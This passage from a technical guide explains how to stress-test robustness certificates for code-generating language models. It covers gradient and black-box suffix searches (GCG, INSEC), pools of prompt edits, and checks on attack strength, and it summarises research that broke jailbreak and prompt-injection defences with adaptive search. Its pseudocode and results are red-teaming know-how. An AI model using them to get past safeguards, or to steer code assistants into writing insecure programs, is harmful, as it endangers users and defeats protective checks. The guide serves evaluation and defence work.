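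Each per-document search could try 2,000 strings, and the curves were still rising when the searches reached that limit. The universal search could try 5,000 strings on ten documents each, for a total of 50,000 queries. Scoring each string on ten documents may also have kept the search away from strings that exploit a quirk of one document and lead to no further improvement. A tester should use the best universal suffix as one of the starting points for every per-prompt search, so that the per-prompt attack can never do worse than the universal one on the same prompts.

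Some certificates cover universal perturbations, and a universal attack is the right way to test them. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, train image classifiers to resist any single perturbation applied to all images. They use the per-image worst case as an upper bound on the damage and tighten it by considering only perturbations that affect several images. Their classifiers were up to 10.3% more accurate on ordinary images than classifiers trained to resist a different perturbation for each image. For code, such a certificate might claim that no permitted suffix breaks more than 20% of prompts from some distribution. One broken prompt would not refute that claim, but a suffix with a failure rate convincingly above 20% on fresh prompts from the distribution would.

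### The search, step by step

A white-box search for a universal suffix can follow this outline:

```
split the prompts into training, validation and test sets
for each starting string s:
    active = [first training prompt]
    repeat T times:
        add up the gradients for s over the active prompts
        use the sum to pick B promising token swaps
        keep the swap with the lowest total loss
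        save s every few steps
        if s succeeds on all active prompts, or progress stalls:
            add the next training prompt to active
choose the saved string that breaks the most validation prompts
append it to the test prompts, generate programs, run the tests
```

Each update is the GCG step from the previous section, with the loss summed over the prompts. The suffix has the same tokens in every prompt, so its gradients all have the same shape and can be added. The suffix also has to pass the earlier tokenisation check on every prompt.

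The gradual schedule comes from Zou and colleagues, who start with one prompt and add the next when the string succeeds on all the prompts so far. The early steps take little compute, and the search already has a string that works on some prompts before more are added. A single prompt on which the string keeps failing could stop the schedule from adding more, so the outline also adds the next prompt when progress stalls. The order of the prompts may affect the result, so runs from different starting strings should use different orders.

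The tester should leave out tasks that the model fails without any suffix. If the model solves 138 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, 38 could go to training, 30 to validation and 70 to the test set, with similar tasks kept in the same set. A run of 500 steps with 256 swaps per step needs at most 4.9 million loss evaluations on the 38 training tasks, compared with 17.7 million for separate attacks on all 138 tasks. If the chosen suffix breaks 18 of the 70 test tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on similar tasks is about 17% to 37%.

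The test also needs a control, such as a neutral comment of the same length. If the neutral comment breaks 10 of the 70 tasks, the optimisation explains only some of the suffix's 18 failures. Both the suffix's failures and the control's still count against a per-prompt certificate that covers appended comments.

A report should give the suffix's success rate on the training prompts, on the test prompts and on other models. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) does this for suffixes that steer a model's behaviour, but tests other models only on the training prompts. A suffix meant for reuse also needs a test on new prompts and a new model together. In the paper's method, a larger model is prompted halfway through the search to rewrite the suffix as coherent text of the same length, and the search continues from the rewrite. This could help a tester whose threat model allows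 only comments that a person might plausibly write, if the later token swaps don't make the text unreadable again.

### Overfitting to the training prompts

A search that tries thousands of strings will find some that look good by luck. Suppose that each of 1,000 candidate strings breaks 10% of all prompts, and that the tester scores them on ten training prompts. Each string has a 0.16% chance of breaking five or more of the ten. If the tries are independent, there is about an 80% chance that at least one string does so. The tester would then report a success rate of at least 50% for a suffix that breaks only 10% of new prompts.

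The usual sign of overfitting is that the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss levels off or rises. Another sign is a suffix that contains variable names or topics from the training tasks and works only on tasks that resemble them. Using more training prompts helps, as does choosing among the saved suffixes on validation data instead of taking the last one. That choice makes the validation result slightly optimistic, so the tester should not use the test set until the suffix is final.

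Overfitting matters less when the aim is to refute a certificate for individual prompts. A suffix that works on only nine training prompts still provides nine counterexamples, if it works on them again when the tester samples fresh programs. The tester needs held-out prompts to support claims about untested prompts.

A suffix may still work better on new prompts from the same benchmark than on prompts from elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues tested each suffix on the other eight datasets, where the model was also asked a different question, the average success rate was 18%. Success rates varied widely, and one suffix succeeded on at least 90% of the documents in five other datasets.

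### INSEC and code completion

The most detailed results for code models come from *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (ICML 2025). Its attack, INSEC, optimises the one fixed comment described earlier without using gradients or the model's weights. It maximises the vulnerability rate, which is the average share of sampled completions that contain a chosen type of security weakness. The study covers 16 types of weakness in five programming languages and optimises a separate comment for each type.

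Every type has twelve completion tasks, split evenly into training, validation and test sets. INSEC keeps a pool of 20 strings, replaces random tokens in each and retains the 20 that most often produce insecure code on the training tasks. After a fixed number of rounds, it picks the final string using the validation tasks. During the search, simple rules written for each weakness decide whether a completion is insecure. The final evaluation uses the analysis tool CodeQL on 100 completions per task. Using a different checker guards against counting a string as successful only because the rules misclassified its completions. In a manual check of 50 cases, 98% of the weaknesses that CodeQL reported were real.

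On the test tasks, the vulnerability rate rose by around 50 percentage points for most of the systems tested, which included StarCoder, CodeLlama-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot as it was in June 2024. For CodeLlama-7B, the rate exceeded 90% on more than a third of the types of weakness. In a separate test, the models filled in missing lines in HumanEval solutions. The share of correct completions fell by less than 22% in relative terms for every system, and hardly at all for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot. All these systems are now old, and the study doesn't show how newer assistants would respond.

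Each weakness has only four test tasks. One hundred completions per task give a precise result for that task but little evidence about other tasks with the same weakness, so the average over all 16 weaknesses (64 test tasks) is more reliable than the result for any single one.

The length of the string affects whether a certificate covers it. On StarCoder-3B, one optimised token was not enough, five worked well, and longer strings brought no clear benefit. The joint certificate for text and images in an earlier section allowed one appended token. A comparable certificate for code would not cover INSEC's comments, but one that allowed ten insertions probably would. INSEC counts tokens with a different model's tokenizer, so a tester would have to recount them with the certified model's tokenizer.

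### Strings written by hand

A tester can also write one comment by hand and append it to every prompt. This is like a universal attack in that every prompt gets the same string, but it involves no search. It tests only one string from the allowed set for each prompt, so even if the comment causes no failures, the other strings remain untested. This issue comes up with the security comment in Tai's study, which the worked example covers.

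In the attack on Jev, the optimised suffixes changed 43% of the answers. Every universal search on the nine datasets started from the same short text, which changed no answers by itself. Five common prompt-injection strategies written by people also changed none. A tester who had tried only these fixed strings would have concluded that the model was robust.

In INSEC, the search improved some starting strings much more than others. The starting strings included random tokens and short comments derived from the training tasks. On StarCoder-3B, they alone brought the vulnerability rate to about 50% on the validation tasks, and the search raised it significantly further. For one weakness in GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the search raised a starting string's rate from 65% to 96%. For another in CodeLlama-7B, the starting string already produced insecure code every time, and the search returned it unchanged.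 A good guess can therefore be enough to refute a certificate. If the guess fails, the report should say that the tester tried one string, not that they ran a universal attack.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* (2024) describes an attack in which a second language model writes a new suffix for each coding task. This is a per-prompt attack, even though it always adds its text in the same place.

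The string must not change the task, whether a person writes it or a search finds it. Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their attacks on sentiment classifiers, and Liu and colleagues barred words that name the subject of the question. For code, the tester could exclude strings that mention the expected output or instruct the model about it.

### Trying the suffix on other models

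A certificate covers one system, so a suffix that breaks a different model does not contradict it. But a tester who cannot compute gradients through the certified system can optimise a suffix on a similar open-weight model and try it on the certified one. If the suffix also breaks the certified system, it is a valid counterexample regardless of how the tester found it.

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* measured how much less effective an attack is when its strings are optimised on a different model from the target. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct wrote insecure code 22% of the time without an attack and 73% of the time with strings optimised on it directly. Strings optimised on StarCoder-3B raised the rate to 55%, and strings from CodeLlama-7B raised it to 59%. These are about 65% and 73% of the increase from direct optimisation, although the models differ in size and architecture.

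Other results on transfer between models are mixed. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) found that strings optimised on one model transfer to other language models that look for vulnerabilities in code. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that strings meant to elicit unsafe answers transferred inconsistently across 13 open models.

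Models trained on the same data may share a weakness. Wallace and colleagues attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They averaged the gradients of two models to find single words, then added these words to the inputs of a third model not used in the search. The third model's accuracy dropped from 91% to about 1% or less on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. The words matched known biases in the models' training data. The same method lowered the third model's accuracy by only 19 points on average on pairs where the second sentence contradicts the first.

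The failure of a suffix borrowed from another model is even weaker evidence for a certificate than the failure of a direct attack, because the suffix may not suit the certified model. A tester with access to the certified model's weights should use borrowed suffixes as extra starting points and continue the search on that model.

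## Searching a fixed pool of prompt edits

In a gradient attack or a suffix search, an algorithm decides which edits to try as it goes along. A fixed pool is a finite list of edits that the tester writes in advance. The tester applies every edit to every prompt and keeps the worst result:

```
for each task in the benchmark:
    for each edit in the pool:
        apply the edit to the task's prompt
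        generate a program and run the tests
    keep the edit with the worst result
```

For `count_even`, a small pool of edits might include replacing "numbers" in the docstring with "integers", renaming the parameter to `items`, adding the comment `# used by the report page`, and rewording the docstring as "Count the even numbers in a list." The method doesn't need the model's weights, so it also works on a hosted assistant, and other people can easily repeat it.

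### Writing the list

Several later test sets build on *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which collects more than 30 kinds of edit for Python prompts in four groups. The docstring edits include typing errors, random capitals, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into German and back. The function-name edits include typing errors and changes of naming style, such as `findCharLong` for `find_char_long`. For the other two groups, the prompt also contains the first half of a correct solution. Syntax edits rewrite that code without changing what it does, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or renaming a variable. Format edits mostly change its layout.

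A parser picks out the names of functions, variables and types so that the docstring edits don't change them. Some edits still alter the task. One published example of synonym substitution replaces "string" with "chain", which a programmer might read as a different data structure. Five annotators compared 150 edited prompts with the originals, and a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of them.

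That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the tester keeps the worst edit for each prompt. If one edit in ten changes the task, a pool of 50 contains about five such edits, and they are more likely than the others to make the tests fail. Even if a sample of the whole pool contains none, the edits that made the tests fail still need to be read, ideally by two people, since judgements of meaning vary. In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025), two annotators rated the similarity of 300 pairs of prompts. The average rating was about 0.95 out of 1, but agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.06 to 0.26. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the ratings are high, so the annotators may have agreed more than these values suggest.

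### Robust pass@1

The usual score for a pool is robust pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's program passes the tests under every edit. For $N$ tasks and $s$ edits, let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the program for task $i$ with edit $j$ passes and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\text{robust pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{1 \le j \le s} c_{ij}.$$

Here is an invented example with five tasks, all of which the model solves without an edit:

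| Task | Synonym | Renamed parameter | Added comment | Reworded docstring | Every edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count_even` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| `reverse_words` | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `largest_gap` | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| `is_sorted` | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| `remove_spaces` | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Share that pass | 80% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 40% |

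The average over all edited prompts is 85%, and no single edit brings the score below 80%, but robust pass@1 is only 40% because the three failures fall on different tasks. If all three had fallen on `is_sorted`, the average for each edit would not change, but robust pass@1 would be 80%. Robust pass@1 therefore can't be calculated from the per-edit averages alone.

In *ReCode*, Wang and colleagues also define robust pass@k for models that sample their programs. The tester runs $n$ rounds and generates one program for each edit in every round. If all the edits pass in $c$ of the rounds, the task scores

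$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen rounds is fully correct. With $n = 10$ and $c = 3$, the score is 30% for $k = 1$ and 92% for $k = 5$. A large $k$ rewards a model for one lucky round, so $k = 1$ suits the test of a certificate better.

### How far scores fall

*ReCode* used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, and generated five versions of each kind of edit. The ten kinds of docstring edit therefore gave 50 edited prompts per task, and a task counted as robust only if all 50 passed. The strongest model tested, CodeGen-16B-mono, scored as follows on HumanEval and on MBPP, another benchmark of short Python problems:

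| Edited part | HumanEval, unedited | HumanEval, every edit | MBPP, unedited | MBPP, every edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| Code syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Code format | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

The unedited scores are higher in the last two rows because those prompts contain half of the solution. Syntax edits did the most damage, although that group had only 30 edits per task. These percentages depend on how many versions the tester tries. When Wang and colleagues raised the number from one to ten, the losses kept growing and levelled off only gradually, especially for docstring and syntax edits. They recommend five versions as a compromise between computation and attack strength, so their scores are probably higher than the true worst case for these kinds of edit.

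Rabbi and colleagues repeated the exercise on models somewhat newer than CodeGen, which is now very old, using 29 kinds of edit in Java, C++ and JavaScript. They also replaced HumanEval's seven or so tests per problem with more than 700. In Java, Magicoder, which has about seven billion parameters, solved 63% of the tasks without an edit and 42% when all five versions of a docstring edit had to pass. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 55% to 27%. The extra tests made little difference to the size of these losses. With the original tests, Magicoder fell from 65% to 45%.

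They conclude that C++ is the most fragile of the three languages, but the results for the older models support this better than those for the newer ones. For both Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, docstring edits caused a smaller relative loss in C++ than in Java or JavaScript.

An edit can also turn a failure into a success, which is useful if the system can check its own output. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that translates C into Rust. The system compiles each translation, compares its behaviour with the original on automatically generated inputs, and asks the model to repair any errors. The researchers prepared 51 kinds of edit that leave the C program's behaviour unchanged, and found that the variety could improve the system's results. A tester of such a system should run every edit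 through the whole repair loop, because the loop may fix a faulty first draft before the user receives it.

### What a finished pool settles

If the decoder is deterministic and the tester has run every edit on every task, the result is exact for that pool. Suppose a certificate claims that none of 50 listed edits breaks any of the 138 tasks a model solves. After 6,900 runs, the tester knows whether the claim is true for that model and those tests, without needing a confidence level. Greedy decoding can still vary slightly between runs on a graphics card, so it is worth repeating a few hundred runs to check whether the programs match.

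Edits outside the pool may also be harmless, but the 50 successes don't establish that, because the tester chose the pool by hand and may have favoured edits that any model would handle. The docstring of `count_even` has eight words, so if each had five acceptable substitutes, there would be $6^8 - 1$, or about 1.7 million, edited docstrings, and the pool would contain about 0.003% of them.

A tester who wants to say something about untested edits can draw the pool at random from a stated distribution. An example would be to pick two words of the docstring at random and replace each with a random entry from its list of synonyms. If a fraction $p$ of the distribution breaks the prompt, the chance that $n$ independent draws all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ after $n$ passes is the value for which this chance is 5%:

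$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 23$, the size of the pool in the worked example, this gives 12.2%. So even if all 23 edits had been random draws and all had passed, about one edit in eight could still be harmful. It takes 59 passes to bring the limit below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%. If the draws were uniform, a limit of 1% would still allow nearly 17,000 of the 1.7 million docstrings to be harmful. Random pools can therefore support an average-case guarantee, but a worst-case certificate needs a proof or a complete search.

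Running the same 23 edits on 138 tasks takes 3,174 runs but tests only 23 edits. If one edit in ten were harmful on every task, the experiment would miss the problem 9% of the time, however many tasks it included. Drawing a new random edit for each task avoids this. If all 138 tasks then pass, the average failure rate across the tasks is below about 2.2% with 95% confidence, though the rate on any one task could be much higher. Duplicates also reduce the number of different edits tested. Rabbi and colleagues point out that some kinds of edit are deterministic, and that others produce identical versions when the text is as short as a function name.

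### When the decoder samples

With sampled decoding, the worst result across a pool of edits looks bad even if the edits have no effect. Suppose a model solves a task 90% of the time however the prompt is worded. If the tester generates one program for each of 23 edits, there is a 91% chance that at least one program fails and the task counts as broken.

Sampling more programs per edit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With ten programs per edit, there is an 81% chance that seven or fewer pass for at least one of the 23 edits. The tester would then report that the worst edit lowers the pass rate from 90% to 70% or less, even though it has no effect.

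As with candidates from a gradient attack, the tester should rerun the chosen edit with fresh samples, perhaps 200, and report only those results. They give an unbiased estimate for that edit but may understate the worst case for the pool, since noise in the first round may have hidden a more harmful edit. It therefore makes sense to rerun the three or four edits that looked most harmful in the first round and allow for the number of comparisons.

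Sampling may account for some of the losses in the multi-language study. Rabbi and colleagues describe their decoding as greedy but set the temperature to 0.2, which leaves some randomness. They also report a more lenient score that requires only three of the five versions to pass. Under that rule, Magicoder's score on Java docstrings rises from 42% to 56%, not far below its unedited 63%, and Qwen2.5-Coder does slightly better with format edits (81%) than without them (77%). The unedited scores are the same under both rules, which suggests that they ran each unedited prompt only once. It would be fairer to run the unedited prompt five times and require all five runs to pass.

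### Making the pool adaptive

A pool written in advance ignores everything the tester learns from running it. An adaptive version starts from the same list and builds on the edits that came closest to causing a failure:

```
beam = [the unedited prompt]
repeat up to r times:
    candidates = each prompt in beam plus one more edit
    drop candidates that change the task or exceed the edit limit
    score the candidates
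    if a candidate fails its tests, confirm it and stop
    beam = the three candidates with the lowest scores
```

The score has to distinguish between prompts that all pass. A tester with access to the weights can use the margin between the correct and the faulty token, and a tester without access can use the share of sampled programs that pass. A pool of 23 edits has 253 pairs, and this search tries about 66 of them.

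A greedy search can miss edits that do damage only in combination. Renaming the parameter `numbers` to `x` or shortening the docstring to "Return how many are even" may be harmless alone, because the word "numbers" still appears in the part left unedited. After both edits, the prompt no longer specifies what `x` contains. Testing all 253 pairs would find this failure, but it shouldn't count against the model, because a human programmer would have to guess too. Combined edits therefore need their own check that the prompt still specifies the same task, and they use more of the certificate's edit limit.

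The tester can also add more edits of whichever kind does the most damage. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, found that edits to whole sentences affected code models least and edits to single words affected them more, so synonyms are a reasonable place to start. If the system has a defence, the tester should add more of the edits it handles worst. When Rabbi and colleagues had Magicoder repair each edited docstring before writing the program, the repair helped a little with simple edits and sometimes made results worse for edits that affect meaning. Against such a system, another hundred synonyms would be more useful than another hundred typing errors. Edits chosen this way are no longer random draws, so the formula for the upper limit does not apply.

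Paul and colleagues use an adaptive pool to estimate the smallest harmful change. They replace words in a task description with near neighbours from a table of word vectors, then replace more words in the resulting paraphrases. They sort the paraphrases by distance from the original, run the closest first, and stop at the first failure. If nothing fails, they generate more. They prove that this finds the true minimum distance if the pool contains every permitted paraphrase up to the point of failure.

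They tested Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon on 900 Java tasks. On average, the models failed once two or three words had changed, and the search needed only about 15 programs per task. On more complex tasks, the models failed after smaller changes.

The models may be more robust than these results suggest. Paul and colleagues deliberately allow ungrammatical paraphrases, and one of their examples is a request for a program to replace "a specified protagonist while another character". They also count a failure whenever the new program behaves differently from the one written for the original description. If a model's programs differed by chance 5% of the time, a run of 15 would include at least one false failure 54% of the time.

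The pools were probably incomplete, so an error in the other direction is also possible. A 17-word description, about the average length for the textbook tasks, has 3,485 paraphrases with one or two words replaced if each word has five candidate replacements. The average pool held 236 paraphrases, so it could have left out a closer failure.

### Edits against methods for secure code

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues used a small pool of prompt edits to test three methods meant to make models write safer programs. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder fine-tunes it, and PromSec repeatedly repairs a program and rewrites the prompt. GPT-4o produced the edited prompts. One edit turned comments into a beginner's informal questions, another removed all but one comment, and a third reversed security advice, so that "validate inputs" became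 "disable input validation".

With the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model, SVEN's programs passed CodeQL's security checks 93.7% of the time on the original prompts. The rate fell by about 13 percentage points with reversed advice and by 9 with informal questions. SafeCoder, on CodeLlama-7B, fell from 89.0% to 80.6% with reversed advice, and to between 86% and 87% with each of three other edits. Reversed advice doesn't belong in a pool of edits that keep the task the same, because a model that disables validation is doing what the prompt asked. SafeCoder lost less than three points on average under any other single edit.

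These are averages for each edit and, as in the table of five tasks, they don't determine the worst case for each prompt. SafeCoder's failure rates under the four edits add up to 60%. If the tester had kept the worst edit for each prompt, the average rate of secure programs could have been anywhere from 40% to 81%.

The audit then used 67 Python tasks with unit tests that check both function and security. The table compares the share of programs that CodeQL passed with the share that passed the unit tests. Missing programs count as failures.

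| Method | Prompts | CodeQL | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | original | 66.3% | 5.8% |
| SVEN | reversed advice | 61.0% | 1.3% |
| SVEN | informal questions | 49.6% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | original | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| SafeCoder | reversed advice | 71.8% | 2.8% |
| SafeCoder | informal questions | 37.3% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | original | 98.5% | 13.3% |
| PromSec | reversed advice | 99.4% | 3.1% |
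| PromSec | informal questions | 99.6% | 4.8% |

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* gives a headline range of 3% to 17% for programs that are secure and functional under attack. The range comes from a "consensus" score, which is supposed to count only programs that pass the unit tests and satisfy every analyser. That score can't be higher than the unit-test pass rate. But on the original prompts, SVEN has a consensus score of 7.0% and a unit-test pass rate of 5.8%, so the unit-test figures are safer to use.

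Even on the original prompts, only 3.0% of SafeCoder's programs were both working and secure, or about 20 out of 670. Each task was attempted ten times, so a fall to 1.3% could come from one or two tasks. PromSec started with a higher share. Reversed advice cut that share by about three quarters, but PromSec's CodeQL score rose slightly because many of the repaired programs no longer ran. A tester who used CodeQL to pick the worst edit for PromSec would have concluded that neither edit did harm.

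## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A failed attack supports a certificate only if the attack was likely to find a violation if one existed. Researchers testing their own defences have often concluded that a defence was strong when their attack was too weak to break it, so a tester needs evidence that the attack was strong enough.

### Defences that failed later tests

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that some defences for image classifiers stopped gradient attacks only by making the gradients useless. Images that fooled the classifiers still existed, and an attack that worked around the useless gradients could find them. Researchers call this problem gradient masking.

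*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned such lessons into a checklist. Above all, it recommends adaptive attacks, meaning that the tester should study how the defence works, ask what could defeat it, and build that attack. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because their designers tuned those settings against older defences. The advice had limited effect. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and two co-authors found that 13 newer defences were also less robust than their papers had claimed.

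In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repaired the original attacks on seven image defences. The table gives the share of 100 images that each model still classified correctly under attack.

| Defence | Problem with the original attack | Repair | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients vanished in the last layer | Use the raw scores in the loss | 95% | 1% |
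| k-Winners-Take-All | The loss jumped between nearby images | Average over noise, take more steps | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | The loss changed from run to run | Average over noise, take more steps | 32% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Only ten steps | 100 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial images | Tiny gradients, too few steps | Rescale the gradients, take more steps | 77% | 1% |
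| JPEG compression | The attack left out the compression | Include the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | The search got stuck in the "reject" class | Change the loss, take more steps | 75% | 3% |

Most of the repairs were simple, and none needed a new kind of attack.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) similarly attacked 12 defences for language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or other data that an assistant reads). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

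- Three defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO adds an optimised text meant to prevent harmful answers.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on known attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to flag suspicious text.
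- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the assistant again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the assistant still takes the same actions.

All the attacks followed the same loop:

```
repeat until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out:
    propose several candidate texts
    score each one, if possible on the complete defended system
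    select the most promising
    update the search in the light of the scores
```

GCG is a version of this loop that uses the gradient to propose token swaps. In Nasr and colleagues' main search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated eight new candidates at a time, based on earlier attempts and the system's responses to them. A second language model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because success or failure alone doesn't show whether the search is making progress. Nasr and colleagues also trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

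The next table compares the success rates of the search attack, limited to 800 queries, and one fixed injection text. The scenarios come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools such as email.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed text | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
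| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so the zeros in that column are not evidence for or against the defences. The search succeeded often enough to allow a comparison, and its results suggest that Spotlighting and PIGuard give GPT-5 Mini some protection.

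The other defences did no better. The search attack raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from a reported 2% to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ. It also switched Data Sentinel's model to the attacker's task about as effectively as if there had been no defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, 76% of attacks designed without knowledge of MELON's design succeeded against it, as did 95% of those that used that knowledge. The title of MELON's paper calls it a "provable defense", so there is good reason to check exactly what a proof assumes about the attacker.

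The study provides little evidence about gradient attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran GCG only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They consider gradient methods for text unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly. GCG also takes a lot of computation, since its published form evaluates 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates to optimise one 20-token suffix. These objections are mostly about converting gradients into tokens, so they matter much less for certificates about embedding shifts than for certificates about text edits.

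Even the search attack succeeded on only 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted, while at least one participant succeeded on every scenario. The comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. The best single participant succeeded on 75%. Someone testing a certificate for text edits should therefore spend a few hours trying to break it by hand.

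### Does the loss measure the right failure?

It makes sense to check the loss and its gradient first, because a fault in either can invalidate everything that follows. Tramèr and his co-authors ask for a consistent loss, one where a better value always means a stronger attack. For code, the tester can save about 50 points from different stages of several attacks, generate 20 programs at each, and compare the loss with the share of programs that fail their tests. If the loss improves steadily while the failure rate stays at zero, the attack is optimising the wrong quantity. The margin at the deciding token or a reward for failed tests may work better. If the certificate bounds some other quantity, such as the probability of generating a passing program under noise, the tester should compare the loss with that instead.

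As described in the section on projected gradient descent, the Circuit Breakers defense looked nearly perfect against an attack with a fixed target text. Geisler and colleagues rewarded harmful answers of any wording instead, which raised the attack's success rate to 50% in their best result.

No single loss works best against every defense. Pintor and colleagues compared two standard losses, cross-entropy and a ratio of differences between the model's scores. Against defensive distillation, cross-entropy left 99% of images correctly classified and the ratio left none. Against a detector of adversarial images, cross-entropy left 3% and the ratio left 68%. An attack is therefore worth running with at least two losses that work differently.

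### Is the gradient correct?

The tester can check the gradient $g$ by shifting the embedding slightly in both directions and measuring the loss $J$:

$$g \cdot u \approx \frac{J(E + hu) - J(E - hu)}{2h},$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $h$ is a small step. The best direction to try first is that of the gradient itself, where the answer should equal the gradient's length. A random direction is much less useful, because in 81,920 dimensions its slope is typically only 1/286 as large and rounding errors may hide it. Repeating the test with $u$ confined to one row at a time can reveal an error that affects only some tokens.

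The step $h$ must be neither too small nor too large. Suppose the loss is about 1.5, the gradient has length 3, and $h$ is 0.001. The two losses should differ by 0.006, but neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. If the software stores the loss in that format, the measured slope will be 0 or 3.9 instead of 3. A much larger step avoids the rounding but introduces errors from the curvature of the loss. The tester should compute the loss in 32 bits, try several values of $h$, and look for a range in which the measured slope barely changes.

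Software that stores weights in four bits usually converts them back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying, so the loss still varies almost smoothly with the embedding and gradient attacks can still work. Rounding the intermediate values to eight bits is more of a problem, because it makes the loss a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere. The software may then return a gradient of zero or substitute the gradient of the unrounded function. The tester can check whether the substitute is useful by comparing it with a finite difference taken across many of these steps. If it isn't, the tester can compute gradients on a 16-bit copy of the model and try each candidate attack on the quantised system.

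A correct gradient can still be too small to use. If the model scores the correct token 20 points above the next best, the other tokens have a combined probability of around $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The gradient of the correct token's log-probability is about that size, and the 16-bit format float16 rounds it to zero. An attack can avoid this by lowering the margin between the two scores instead. Defensive distillation caused a similar problem, and the repaired attack used the raw scores to avoid it.

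Some systems contain a step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. The repaired attack ran the real compression when computing the output, but assumed the compression left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This works if the step's output resembles its input. It is unlikely to work for a step that rewrites a prompt in different words, where a search over text makes more sense.

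Leaving such a component out of the attack can greatly weaken it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked a Llama 3 chat model protected by a filter for improbable text. Their attack succeeded on 88% of prompts when they optimised it on the complete system and on 8% when they optimised it on the model alone. It succeeded on 9% when they didn't ensure that the tokens were the same during optimisation and testing.

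### Does success rise with the radius?

Every change allowed at a small radius is also allowed at a larger one, so an ideal attack never does worse when the radius grows. If PGD breaks 12 tasks at a radius of 0.05 but only nine at 0.10, the second run must have missed at least three breakable tasks. The step size may be wrong for the larger radius. Starting each run from the best shift found at the previous radius prevents such a drop.

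The curve should continue well beyond the certificate's radius, until the attack succeeds almost every time. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for any attack with a limited radius. If the curve stays at zero far past the certified radius and then rises steeply, the model may have a large safety margin. If it never rises, something is wrong with the attack.

With no limit on the radius, an attack on the embeddings should nearly always succeed. A failing point exists for `count_even`, because the tester can replace the row for "even" with the row for "odd". The unbounded attacks on chat models described earlier succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Pintor and colleagues ran this check on six published image classifiers, using two standard attacks and ten images for each. For every classifier, the attacks failed on at least two of the ten images, even with no limit on how much the images could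 change. The published accuracies under attack may therefore be too high. When an unbounded attack fails, the usual causes are a loss with flat regions or gradients that the attack doesn't rescale.

### Would more steps or restarts help?

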